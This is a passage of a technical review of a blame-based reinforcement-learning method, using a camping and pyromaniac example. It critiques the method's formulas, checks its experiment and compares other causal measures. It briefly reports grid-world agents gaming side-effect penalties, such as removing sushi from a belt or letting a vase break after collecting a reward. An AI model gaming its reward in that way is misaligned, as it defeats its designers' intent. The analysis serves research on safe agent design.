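The agent has to estimate waiting times, so Herlau includes a caution parameter, *c* (η in the paper). The method uses the mean plus *c* standard deviations for the waiting time after the chosen action, and the mean minus *c* standard deviations for the longest waiting time. Both changes reduce the score, so a positive *c* gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. Herlau mistakenly describes the mean plus *c* standard deviations as the ½ + *c* percentile. If *c* is ½, that would be the 100th percentile, but half a standard deviation above the mean is only about the 69th percentile of the normal distribution that the method assumes.

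Herlau also claims that the record keeps the score between 0 and 1. Apart from the cases of 0/0, this is true when *c* is 0, as it was in the experiment, because the record is then at least as long as any wait now available, including the wait after the chosen action. But the claim is false when *c* is positive. If *c* is 0.5 and the agent takes the best delaying action, with a mean wait of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 4, the score is 1 − 12/8 = −0.5. Multiplying it by the penalty of −100 gives a reward of 50.

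In the camping example, the pyromaniac's waiting time has a mean of 9 steps and a standard deviation of about 9.5. With *c* at 0.5, the score for the pyromaniac's act is about −2.2, so the agent gains about 220 points when the pyromaniac burns the forest down. With *c* at 1, the longest waiting time becomes negative and the score is about 39, so the agent loses about 3,900 points for a fire it could not influence. The choice of *c* therefore affects more than the speed of learning, contrary to Herlau's claim about *c* and the other parameters.

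The obvious fix is to replace negative scores with 0. *Quantifying Harm* and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) both use a cut-off of this kind. The cut-off would also excuse some agents that did hasten the event. If the agent's action has a mean wait of 6 steps, the best alternative has a mean of 10 and both have a standard deviation of 4, the score with *c* at 0.5 is 1 − 8/8 = 0, although the agent has brought the event forward by four steps. This may be acceptable as a consequence of giving agents the benefit of the doubt. But the cut-off doesn't change the score of 39, and adding an upper limit of 1 would leave the agent fully to blame for the pyromaniac. The designer also has to keep *c* small enough for the longest waiting time to stay positive, which for this pyromaniac means below about 0.95.

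We could instead add *c* standard deviations to both waiting times. The score then stays between 0 and 1, but uncertainty no longer favours the agent, and an action can receive blame merely because its waiting time is more predictable. If *c* = 0.5 and two actions both have a mean wait of 10 steps, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, the more predictable one scores 1 − 10.5/12 = 0.125.

### One better action or a better policy

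Herlau's waiting times assume that the agent takes a given action and then returns to its current policy. The longest waiting time is therefore the longest the agent could achieve by changing one action without changing its policy.

Suppose that a risky act has a 0.5 chance of setting off the event at each step, and a careful act has a 0.01 chance. An agent that always takes the risky act has a waiting time of 1 step. If it takes the careful act once and the risky act from then on, it has a 99% chance of surviving the first step, and it can then expect to survive 1 more, for a total of 2. The longest waiting time is therefore 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 steps, and the score is 1 − 1/1.98, or about 0.50. An agent that always took the careful act would have a waiting time of 99 steps. Compared with that policy, the risky agent scores 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99.

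Oddly, a careful agent that takes the risky act only once also scores about 0.50, because its waiting time falls by almost the same proportion, from 99 steps to 50. In this example the later policy multiplies both waiting times by the same factor, which cancels out, so the score cannot distinguish an agent that takes the risk habitually from one that takes it once. One could defend this by saying that the score is meant for judging individual acts, not the agent's character.

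That defence fails when preventing the event takes more than one action. Suppose that a campfire will reach the trees in 10 steps, and that the agent could hold it back for 100 by filling a bucket and then pouring it on the fire. The agent's policy is never to pour. Filling the bucket gains no time because the agent would not then pour it, and pouring gains no time because the bucket is empty. With the rest of the policy so bad, no single change of action delays the fire, and the agent scores 0. It would score 0.9 if compared with the best delaying policy.

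A designer can repair this by having the agent learn a second table of waiting times, which assumes that every later action also delays the event as long as possible. Krakovna and colleagues build a similar assumption into their measure, which credits the agent with the best policy for reaching each state. The extra table takes more memory and more experience, since the agent has to try actions that delay the event, which it would otherwise avoid. It also sets a very demanding standard, by which almost everybody who goes camping is to blame for a forest fire, since the best way to delay one may be to patrol the forest day and night.

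### Failing to stop the pyromaniac

The formula compares the agent's action with the best delaying action, whether or not anyone could expect the agent to take it. Suppose the agent can telephone a ranger, which would reduce the pyromaniac's chance of striking from 0.1 to 0.01 per step and so raise his average wait from 9 steps to 99. An agent that camps safely and doesn't call scores 1 − 9/99, about 0.91, for the pyromaniac's act. That act is a cause of the fire, and Herlau's method uses the largest score of any cause, so the agent loses about 91 points for a fire it did not light.

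This can bring back the original problem. Safe camping without a call now gives 10 − 91 = −81, and unsafe camping gives 20 − 100 = −80. The agent will normally prefer to call the ranger, but if the penalty for calling is more than 90 points, burning the forest down is once again its best choice. This effect does not appear in Herlau's experiment because the agent there cannot stop the pyromaniac.

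Blaming somebody for an omission is sometimes justified. A fire warden who sees the pyromaniac and does not call the ranger seems almost as bad as one who helps the pyromaniac. Beckers and colleagues note that causal models can treat the absence of an action as a cause, such as when somebody breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plants. It is hard to separate such cases from those in which the agent merely failed to do a favour.

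Two accounts of harm offer ways to do this. Both use the example of a person who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend is worse off than he might have been, but the person does not seem to have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues say that an act causes harm only if the result is worse than a default level of well-being. The friend had no claim to the clubs, so his default is to go without them. A waiter in the United States expects a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, but the same customer would not harm a waiter in a country without tipping.

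Richens and colleagues instead choose a default action to compare against. The default for a passer-by is not to treat a sick patient, so a passer-by who doesn't treat one does no harm. The default for a doctor whose guidelines require a treatment is to give it. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent that takes the default action can then never cause harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the treatment is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues would answer that we should compare the treatment with no treatment here, because we want to know what the drug did, not whether the doctor behaved properly.

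We can adapt either idea to timing by replacing the longest waiting time with a default one and setting negative scores to 0. In the table, we assume that giving the pyromaniac a lift would shorten the wait to 4 steps.

| What the agent does | Waiting time | Score for a camper (default 9) | Score for a fire warden (default 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the ranger | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing about the pyromaniac | 9 | 0 | 0.91 |
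| Gives the pyromaniac a lift | 4 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

The measure could be refined further by following *Quantifying Harm*, which compares the actual result with the default or the available alternative, whichever is worse. By analogy, if a warden has a broken telephone and cannot make the pyromaniac wait longer than 9 steps, the warden's result should be compared with a wait of 9 steps, not 99.

With these changes the scores look right, but someone has to set the defaults, and neither account provides a method for doing so. An agent cannot learn them from the camping task, because the task does not show whether the agent is a camper or a warden. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general method and accept that reasonable people will disagree.

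Always comparing the agent's action with doing nothing would avoid the choice, but it can give agents bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested several such baselines on simple grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state often took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing the agent's results with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning fixed this but caused another problem. When the task was to save a vase from falling off a belt, some agents collected the reward for picking it up and then put it back to break, because it would have broken if they had done nothing.

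In the baseline that worked best in these experiments, the agent does nothing instead of its *latest* action. The agent also has to simulate what would follow, to catch delayed effects such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. In the camping example, this baseline clears the agent that camps safely of blame, because the pyromaniac would strike just as soon if the agent did nothing. It also clears the negligent warden.

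Krakovna and colleagues mention a worse case, in which a car on a winding road will crash at the next bend if the driver does nothing. A penalty measured from a baseline of doing nothing can't discourage damage that the crash would have done anyway. For the same reason, a driver who deliberately steered off the road at that bend would score 0 for the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to specify the right default for driving and for every other task.

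### The fatal antidote

The snake's poison would have killed Billy after two hours, but the doctor gave him an antidote that killed him after twelve. The formula gives this action a score of 0 because it delayed his death the longest. Withholding the antidote would have scored 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. The score of 0 is plainly wrong as a measure of what caused the death, but it is more reasonable as a measure of blame, because the doctor gave Billy ten more hours. The score also depends on what else the doctor could have done. If another treatment would have kept Billy alive for 1,000 hours, giving the antidote scores 0.99.

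However, Herlau's method applies the formula to the causes of the death, not to the death itself, so it never compares the twelve hours with the two. One cause is that the doctor gave the antidote, so the method calculates how far the doctor could have put off giving it. Giving the antidote makes that event happen immediately, so the score is 1 and the doctor takes the full penalty.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case in the literature on harm. An autonomous car has no time to warn its driver, Bob, about a stationary car ahead, so it steers into a safety fence. This injures him, but much less badly than a collision would have. On their definition the car harmed Bob, because the fence injured him and he would otherwise have been unhurt if we hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the other car. But it did not *strictly* harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob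 replies that he could have avoided both the fence and the other car if his car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. By the same reasoning, the antidote harmed Billy but did not strictly harm him, unless a safer treatment was available.

Richens and colleagues doubt that any single formula can settle such cases. In one of their examples, a thief steals one dollar from a man, which prevents a second thief from stealing two. In another, a woman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two examples have the same causal model, yet most of us would say that the thief harmed the man and would hesitate to say that the woman harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues therefore use two measures. Direct harm ignores the act's effect on the other wrongdoer, and total harm includes it. They choose between the measures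 by moral judgement, using direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

The simplest repair to Herlau's method is to score the outcome as well as its causes and use the smaller number. The doctor then scores 0. The agent that burns the forest still scores 1, because its fire comes at once and the pyromaniac's would have come 9 steps later. However, anyone who accidentally delayed a death would also score 0. If a murderer gave Billy a slow poison that happened to neutralise the snake's venom, and Billy died after twelve hours, the murderer would score 0.

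## Estimating waiting times and training an agent to avoid blame

While it learns how to behave, Herlau's agent uses trial and error to estimate the waiting times that its blame score depends on.

### Learning how long an event takes

Let *p* be the chance that the event occurs at the present step, given the state and the action. If it occurs, the wait is 0. If it doesn't, one step has passed and the agent goes on waiting from the next state. The mean wait *m* is therefore

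*m* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*′),

where *m*′ is the mean wait from the next state if the agent follows its current policy. The pyromaniac strikes with probability 0.1 at every step, so the next wait looks exactly like the present one and *m*′ = *m*. The equation becomes *m* = 0.9(1 + *m*), which gives *m* = 9.

The agent can estimate mean waits without solving this equation. It estimates *p* by counting how often the event occurs in each state after each action. It also keeps a table of mean waits and, after every step, moves the relevant entry part of the way towards (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*′), taking *m*′ from the same table. Q-learning improves its estimates of reward in the same way. If the pyromaniac's entry starts at 0 and moves 5% of the way each time, it takes about 920 updates to come within 1% of the correct value.

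The caution parameter also requires a standard deviation, which the agent gets from the mean of the squared wait, *m*₂. If the event does not occur now, the wait is one step longer than the next wait, and squaring 1 + *T*′ gives 1 + 2*T*′ + *T*′². Hence

*m*₂ = (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*m*′ + *m*₂′).

For the pyromaniac, *m*₂ = 0.9(1 + 18 + *m*₂), so *m*₂ = 171. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 90 and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

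Herlau's update rule for the second moment agrees with this, but the equation printed just before it squares the average of the next waits instead of averaging their squares. Suppose the next wait is equally likely to be 0 or 20 steps. The whole wait is then 1 or 21 steps, with a variance of 100, but the printed equation gives a variance of 0. A footnote also reverses a sign in the rule for partial updates, which would push every estimate away from the data. Both look like slips in the text, and the first is harmless when the caution parameter is 0.

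Herlau's equation for the mean has a subtler problem. It averages the next wait *m*′ over every possible next state, but should include only cases in which the event has not just occurred. This matters for the pyromaniac because his strike ends the episode, and the agent then has no next wait to look up.

### A guess for what happens after the episode

The agent observes nothing after an episode ends, so Herlau assumes a further wait with a mean of 10 steps and a variance of 10, and reports that the method was robust to different choices. Herlau describes this assumption as dispersed, although its standard deviation is about 3.2 steps, a third of the real value for the pyromaniac.

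With this guess, the pyromaniac's act is 1 + 10 = 11 steps away if the agent burns the forest and 9 steps away if it camps safely. These are close, so the agent does not conclude that it can hold the pyromaniac back by burning the forest first.

The guess also affects the wait for the agent's own unsafe fire. An agent that has camped safely will not light one in that episode, so the true wait is infinite. In the agent's table, however, each step has a 0.1 chance of ending the episode, and the remaining wait is then the assumed 10 steps. The wait *m* therefore satisfies *m* = 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9*m*, so the longest wait in the table is 20 steps.

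### The algorithm

Herlau's program works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of candidate causes and a Q-learning table.
2. In each episode, usually choose the action with the highest value in the table, but sometimes choose one at random. This is called an ε-greedy policy, where ε is the chance of a random choice.
3. After each step, update the chance, the mean wait and the second moment for every cause on the list. Update the record of the longest wait too.
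4. If the episode ends with a fire, fill in the causal model and find all the actual causes of the fire.
5. Calculate the blame for each cause, and replace the penalty of −100 with −100 times the largest score.
6. Add any new causes to the list.
7. Update the Q-learning table after every step in the ordinary way, using the changed reward at the last step.

Suppose the agent camps safely at step 0 and the pyromaniac strikes at step 6. The causal model has *A* = 1, *P* = 1 and *F* = 1, and the only cause of the fire is the pyromaniac's act. The record of the longest wait starts at 11, falls to 9 by step 2 and stays there. The score is 1 − 9/9 = 0, so the agent keeps all 10 points for camping. If it camps unsafely instead, the only cause is its own act, the wait after that act is 0, and the score is 1. It gets 20 points for camping and loses 100.

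The printed listing skips the updates in step 3 when an episode ends. The method would not work if the listing were followed literally, because the pyromaniac always strikes at the last step. The agent would never count a strike, and its estimate of his waiting time would grow without limit. The paper's text uses the assumed wait at the end of an episode, so the program presumably makes the updates there too.

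The list of causes starts out empty, so the agent begins to estimate the waiting time for unsafe camping only after an unsafe camp has burned the forest down. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a real camper would have to learn from fires that other people had caused.

### How much blame is enough

Safe camping earns 10 points if the agent receives no blame for the pyromaniac's act. Unsafe camping earns 20 − 100*B*, where *B* is the blame for the agent's own fire. The two rewards are equal when *B* is 0.1, and unsafe camping earns less when *B* is higher. When unsafe camping always takes effect, *B* should be 1, so the agent could badly underestimate it and still choose safe camping.

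The margin disappears if the agent can't reliably start a fire. Suppose each attempt to set up camp succeeds only with probability *q*, and the agent's policy is to camp safely. If it tries the unsafe site once, the wait for an unsafe fire is 0 with probability *q* and 20 steps otherwise, which averages 20(1 − *q*). The longest wait is 20, so the score is 1 − (1 − *q*) = *q*.

The score for a successful attempt is thus the chance that it would succeed. An agent whose attempts succeed 5% of the time scores 0.05 even when it burns the forest down. It loses 5 of its 20 points, and the remaining 15 are more than a safe camper gets. If the agent adopts unsafe camping as its policy, the score rises only to about 0.07, and burning the forest is still the best choice.

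Setting the wait to 0 for any event that has actually happened would not fix this, because the agent's score for the pyromaniac's act would then be 1 − 0/9 = 1. That act has also happened by the time the agent calculates its blame. The agent avoids blame for the pyromaniac's fire only because the method uses the wait expected beforehand. For the same reason, it avoids blame for its own unlikely successes.

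### The camping experiment

Herlau tested the method on one task, a version of the camping example that unfolds over an uncertain number of steps, and compared it with ordinary Q-learning. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.05, a 10% chance of random actions during training and a discount factor of 0.99. The caution parameter was 0. Herlau trained 50 agents from scratch and ran each for 100 test episodes.

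| Chance that camping takes effect | 1 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, Q-learning | −80.000 | −82.286 ± 0.377 |
| Average return, blame method | −90.008 ± 0.004 | −90.640 ± 0.193 |
| Blame for the agent's unsafe fire | 0.989 | 0.741 ± 0.017 |
| Blame for the pyromaniac's act | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.016 ± 0.009 |

The blame method appears to do worse because the returns use the original rewards, with the full −100 for any fire. Under those rewards, safe camping totals −90 and unsafe camping −80. The agents therefore learned the behaviour Herlau wanted, and the low blame for the pyromaniac suggests they did so for the intended reason.

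The description of the experiment contradicts the results in places. The text says *p*_A is the probability that the agent's actions have *no* effect. If so, an agent with *p*_A = 1 could never camp and would always end with −100, but the reported returns are −80 and about −90. *p*_A must therefore be the probability that an action does take effect, as in the table above.

The text also says that the test episodes included random exploration, while the caption of the results says they did not. The caption must be right for Q-learning in the setting where camping always takes effect, because the return there was exactly −80.000 with no variation, and an agent that chose at random a tenth of the time would sometimes have camped safely. The paper gives 2,000 steps per episode, although an episode with this pyromaniac rarely lasts 50. Perhaps 2,000 is the number of training steps.

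We can check some of the numbers by hand. If camping works 70% of the time and the agent acts first at each step, the pyromaniac beats the agent in about 4% of episodes. A safe camper should then average −90.4, which fits the reported −90.640. The blame for an unsafe fire should be about 0.7, which is close to the reported 0.741.

Other numbers are harder to explain. When camping always works, an average of −90.008 over 5,000 episodes corresponds to four episodes that ended at −100. Herlau attributes such variation to the pyromaniac striking before the agent can camp, but if the pyromaniac could strike that early, it would happen in about one episode in ten.

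The blame of 0.989 must fall short of 1 because of an error in estimating the wait before an unsafe camp takes effect. Herlau attributes the shortfall to all the estimated times being finite, but that can't explain it, because an unsafe camp that always takes effect has a wait of 0, and 0 divided by any finite number is 0. With a longest wait of 20 steps, an error of about a fifth of a step would be enough to produce the missing 0.011.

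When camping works 70% of the time, ordinary Q-learning averages −82.3, slightly worse than the roughly −80.8 expected if all 50 agents had always tried to camp unsafely. The discount may explain the gap. At 0.99 per step, the pyromaniac's later fire lowers a safe camper's discounted return by about 92 points on average, so safe camping is worth about −81.7 and unsafe camping −80. Agents with noisy estimates can easily misjudge which of two such close values is higher, and the result would be explained if seven or eight of them learned to camp safely.

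This also makes the comparison more sensitive to the parameters than Herlau suggests in saying that they affect only the speed of learning. If the pyromaniac struck with probability 0.08 instead of 0.1, his fire would come late enough that ordinary Q-learning would also choose the safe site, and the experiment would show no difference in behaviour between the two methods.

### When the guess is wrong

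The assumed wait of 10 steps is almost the same as the pyromaniac's real wait of 9, and the method depends on this agreement. Herlau gives no results for other assumed waits, but one can work out what the formulas imply for them.

Suppose the assumed wait is 100. The pyromaniac's act then seems to be 101 steps away if the agent burns the forest, but is 9 steps away if the agent camps safely. Burning the forest therefore looks like an excellent way to delay him, and an agent that doesn't burn it scores 1 − 9/101, or about 0.91, for his act. The timing score was meant to avoid this error. The record falls by only one at each step, so the score is still about 0.90 if he strikes at step 9.

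The table shows the average result for different pyromaniacs and guesses. In every case, camping always takes effect, the agent acts first and knows the pyromaniac's real wait, and there is no discount.

| Pyromaniac's chance per step | Real wait | Assumed wait | Safe camper's blame for his act | Total for safe camping | Total for unsafe camping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 0.03 | 7 | −80 |
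| 0.1 | 9 | 20 | 0.31 | −21 | −80 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100 | 0.90 | −80 | −80 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.93 | −83 | −80 |

The second row may explain why Herlau found the method robust. Doubling the guess raises the blame for the pyromaniac's act tenfold, but the agent still prefers the safe site by a wide margin, so its behaviour alone would not reveal the error. The safe site's advantage disappears in the third row, although a discount of 0.99 would restore about 7 points of it by making the pyromaniac's later fire count for less.

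In the last row, the guess is still 10 and only the pyromaniac changes. He is now so quick that the agent could apparently delay him by ten steps by burning the forest first. Safe camping earns less than unsafe camping even with the discount, so the agent goes back to burning the forest.

These figures depend on how the program handles the step at which the pyromaniac strikes. If it uses the guess there too, as the printed equation implies, it also overestimates the wait after safe camping. With a guess of 10, the estimate is 9.5 steps instead of 9. With a guess of 100, the estimate is 52 steps, and the safe camper's average blame is about 0.4 instead of 0.9. The agent would still camp safely, but it would lose about 40 points for something it could not influence.

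Assuming a very short wait would avoid the problem in this example, because burning the forest would never seem to delay anybody. But it would cause the opposite error in a task where the agent can end the episode by having the pyromaniac arrested. The real wait after an arrest would be very long, but the agent would assume a short one, so it would not blame itself for leaving him free.

A better fix would be for the agent to treat the pyromaniac's wait as unknown, rather than guess it, whenever its own fire ends an episode, and to learn it only from the other episodes. A designer with a simulator could also let the simulation run on after the fire to see when the pyromaniac would have arrived. The agent's earlier actions can affect the pyromaniac's act, even though the causal model contains no arrow from the agent's act to his. The model takes his act from the state of the task, which the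 agent can change earlier on, for example by giving him a lift.

### A reward that moves

Q-learning's guarantee of convergence assumes that the reward does not depend on how the agent reached its present state, and the blame method violates this assumption. For example, two agents might be in the same state, with the pyromaniac three steps away and nothing left to do about it. The first agent showed him a short cut two steps ago and has a record of 98, so it scores 1 − 3/98 = 0.97. The second did nothing and has a record of 3, so it scores 0. A Q-learning table has only one entry for the state and action they share, so that entry would settle between the two penalties.

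In principle, the designer can fix this by making the record part of the state. The reward machines that Herlau mentions, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed, handle a similar problem by moving between a few stages and basing the reward on the current one. For the camping example, the stages might be "not yet camped", "camped safely" and "burned". If the agent can observe the stage as well as the ordinary state, the reward no longer depends on past events that the agent can't observe. The record of the longest wait is harder to include because it can take very many values. The designer would have to round it and keep a separate record for every candidate cause.

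A second difficulty would remain, because the waiting times, and therefore the penalty for an act, depend on the agent's current policy. This can lead the unreliable camper to switch from safe to unsafe camping. Suppose each attempt to camp takes effect with probability 0.08. While the agent's policy is to camp safely, an unsafe fire scores 0.08. Unsafe camping then earns 20 − 8 = 12 points, more than the 10 for safe camping, so the agent switches to it.

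After the switch, the waits are shorter. An unsafe attempt gives a mean wait of 10.7 steps and the best delaying action gives 12.3, so the score rises to 0.13. Unsafe camping now earns only 7 points, and the agent switches back to the safe site, where the score drops to 0.08 again. Neither policy is stable, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has at least one best policy that the agent has no reason to leave.

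Herlau claims that the waiting-time estimates converge, but the argument works only if the policy stays the same, and there is no proof that the policy itself converges. In *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, Herlau and Larsen (2022) report a convergence result for a different problem, in which an agent discovers causal variables that it can manipulate and that predict the outcome. The experiment on blame also used a constant learning rate instead of the shrinking one that Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires.

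More recent work on harm keeps the reward fixed during training by estimating harm first. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an individual as harmed if the outcome is strictly worse than it would have been under a specified alternative action. The method estimates this harm for every item in a dataset, subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome, and then trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes. Because the penalties stay fixed, the paper can give an upper limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The limit depends on the error in estimating harm, the error in learning the policy and the choice of starting values. In simulations, the method reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high.

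The designer could apply this idea to the blame method by estimating the waiting times under one policy and then freezing them. That would stop the unreliable camper from switching back and forth, but it would not guarantee a good result. If the designer froze the times while the agent was camping safely, the score for an unsafe fire would stay at 0.08 and the agent would settle on burning the forest.

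### Since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication, an extension or a larger test of Herlau's method. The evidence for it still comes from one small task, in which the designer wrote the causal model, chose a suitable guess for the time after the episode and knew in advance which behaviour was right.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed published attempts to make learning agents behave ethically. They found that different teams rarely used the same test and generally compared their systems with baselines that had no ethical component, instead of with each other. The camping experiment is fairly typical in both respects, though the review does not cite Herlau. Its basic approach, changing the reward function, was also the most common technique in the review, with 22 papers against 8 that changed the policy function.

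Herlau contrasts the method, which has a built-in notion of blame, with others in which the ethics comes from outside the agent, such as from a designer's weights, human demonstrations or a model trained on text. The difference is real but limited, because the designer still supplies the causal model and the penalty, and the agent works out only which of the listed causes it can hasten or delay.

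Researchers have since applied separate parts of the method to harder problems. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) computes actual causes in systems with chance and noise by turning the search into a logic problem for a solver. Its tests include a car climbing out of a valley, a lunar lander and a simulated autopilot for an F-16 fighter. The program searches for the causes of safety violations but does not use them for training. The paper leaves the possibility of such training to future work, along with Markov decision processes.

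Most agents trained on a measure of responsibility use one that isn't based on timing. For example, *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) holds a self-driving car responsible for the risk it adds compared with a safe policy, and *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) assigns tool-using software agents responsibility for failures.

MoralityGym (Rosen, Singh and Gelo, 2026) makes a larger test of the blame method easier to set up. It contains 98 ethical dilemmas in the style of the trolley problem, in a standard format for reinforcement learning. It scores an agent's moral behaviour separately from its success at the task, and existing safe reinforcement learning methods showed clear limitations on it. Running Herlau's agent on it would require writing a causal model for each dilemma and choosing an assumed wait for each cause. Trying several values of that wait, and reporting the blame scores as well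 as the agent's choices, would show whether the method works when nobody has guessed the answer in advance.

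## Measuring control by probability, risk and effect

Herlau's agent must estimate waiting times for events it may never see, so its blame depends partly on a guess. Other researchers measure an agent's control by how much it changes the probability of an event, the risk to others or what happens at the next step. Most of them wanted to explain failures or speed up learning rather than assign blame, but a designer could try any of their measures in place of the timing score.

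### Probability with and without a deadline

Suppose the agent burns the forest at once instead of camping safely. The pyromaniac strikes with probability 0.1 at each step, so the forest would have burned eventually. The agent's choice leaves the probability of a fire at 1 but reduces the expected wait from 9 steps to 0.

With a deadline, the probability depends on timing. After safe camping, the probability that the forest burns within *H* steps is 1 − 0.9^*H*. If the agent burns the forest at once, the probability is 1, so its act raises the probability by 0.9^*H*.

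| Deadline in steps | Chance of a fire after safe camping | Increase if the agent burns the forest at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The same act looks very harmful with a deadline of one step and almost harmless with a deadline of 50. A designer can justify a particular deadline if something important happens then, such as the arrival of a fire crew. Otherwise the choice is arbitrary. Changes in timing also count only if they cross the deadline. If *H* is 10, bringing a fire forward from the eleventh step to the tenth counts in full, but bringing it forward from the tenth step to the first doesn't count at all.

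Using the waiting time avoids this choice because it combines every possible deadline. Adding up the last column for all values of *H* gives 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, the number of steps that the act removed. Discounting is equivalent to a random deadline. If the deadline has a 1% chance of passing at each step, the pyromaniac beats it about 92% of the time anyway, so burning the forest at once adds only 0.08.

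Probabilities work better than waiting times when the event may never happen. Suppose an act raises the chance of a fire ever occurring from 50% to 90%. The mean waiting time is infinite either way because some runs never have a fire, so the timing score has no definite value without a guess about what happens after the episode.

*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* introduces a formal language for comparisons like these. It defines a causal effect as the difference between two probabilities, and it separates what will happen if the agent does something from what would have happened if it had done so. With a deadline of ten steps, burning the forest will add 0.35 to the chance of a fire. But suppose the run is over, and the agent camped safely and the pyromaniac struck at the seventh step. Burning the forest at once would then have added nothing, because if the pyromaniac's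 luck stays the same, the forest would have burned by the deadline anyway.

### Probability-raising causes

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022) apply an old philosophical idea to Markov decision processes: a cause comes before its effect and makes it more likely. They treat the cause and the effect as sets of states and require that

Pr(effect | cause) > Pr(effect).

These probabilities depend on the agent's policy, so the inequality has to hold under every policy that can reach the cause. The strict version of the definition requires each state in the cause to raise the probability, while the global version requires this only of the set as a whole. The global version suits questions about who caused an effect, because we can assign each agent the states where it makes the decisions and look for a cause among them.

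For example, suppose there is no pyromaniac, and a campfire spreads beyond its pit 20% of the time. The forest burns in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the rest, for other reasons such as lightning. If the agent camps, the forest therefore has a 26% chance of burning. The spread of the campfire raises that chance to 90%, so it is a probability-raising cause.

A cause may explain only some occurrences of its effect, so *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) also studies measures of a cause's quality. Recall is the share of effects that the cause preceded, here 18 out of 26, or 69%. The coverage ratio divides the number of effects that the cause preceded by the number that it did not, which gives 18/8 = 2.25. The f-score combines recall with the 90% chance that a fire follows the cause, and is 0.78.

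Unsafe camping does not meet this definition, although its timing score is 1. With the pyromaniac present, the fire is already certain, so no state can raise its probability. Unsafe camping also fails without him, because a policy that always camps unsafely is sure to reach the unsafe camp, and learning that the agent has reached it does not change the probability of a fire. The definition is therefore better at finding dangerous chance events, such as a spreading campfire, than at judging the agent's own decisions.

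Methods for finding these causes used to require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Probabilistic Causes for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, Oura, Fainekos and colleagues (2026) learn the causes from samples instead. This is harder when the two sides of the inequality are very close. If the campfire spread in 95% of runs instead of 20%, the two sides would be 90% and 86%, and an agent would need many episodes to tell them apart.

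Oura and colleagues add restarts to the process, which reduces the test to two questions about conditional probabilities. Their method does not require the probability of the effect in the original process. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each value and narrows the gap as data arrive. At any time, it can sort the states into causes, non-causes and undecided cases. Oura and colleagues prove a limit on the number of samples required and report fast, reliable results on two benchmarks. The undecided category would be useful for assigning blame, since Herlau's agent produces a score even when it has very little experience.

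*Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) studies a process with a known general form but unknown exact probabilities. It looks for sets of states that each have at least a chosen probability of being a cause. Together, the sets cover as many of the bad runs as possible, and removing any of them would weaken the guaranteed coverage.

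### The lowest probability the agent can still achieve

In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) avoid the dependence on policy by assuming the best possible behaviour from now on. They define the *grit* of an event as the lowest probability of the event that any future course of action could achieve, and its *reachability* as the highest. If a ball is heading for the edge of the screen in a video game, the grit of losing the point is 0 while the player can still be certain of hitting the ball, and 1 once no action could hit it.

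An agent can learn both grit and reachability by ordinary reinforcement learning. To learn grit, the designer gives the agent a reward of −1 when the event happens, with no other reward and no discount. The best policy then avoids the event as well as possible, and its expected total reward is minus the grit. If the reward is +1 instead, the best policy's expected total reward is the reachability.

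Grit avoids one of Herlau's objections to probability. The careful and careless campers looked alike over 500 steps only on the assumption that both would keep camping in the same way. If the agent can put the fire out after one step, the grit is the chance that the fire spreads in that step, which is 0.01 after the careful act and 0.5 after the careless one.

For Fatemi and Gowda, an event is a change in one or more variables over a short time. An event *A* is a cause of *B* if it meets these conditions:

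- *A* ends before *B* begins, or just as it begins.
- *A* raises the expected grit of *B*, which then stays above its earlier level until *B* happens.
- The variables that changed in *A* contributed to this rise, and their contribution outweighs any negative contributions from other variables.

The method calculates a variable's contribution over small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in the variable by how much grit changes per unit of that variable, then it adds up the results. If a variable rises by 2, and each unit adds 0.1 to grit at the start and 0.3 at the end, the average is 0.2 per unit and the contribution is about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

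Fatemi and Gowda tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that tracks blood glucose and 12 other signals. The event to be explained was blood glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre. In one run, the patient took insulin at time 180 and the event followed at time 312. Grit rose when the insulin arrived, and only the signal for insulin under the skin contributed, so the method identified the insulin as the cause. In another run, grit rose at times 180 and 510, but the first rise was reversed before the event occurred, so only the second dose counted as a cause.

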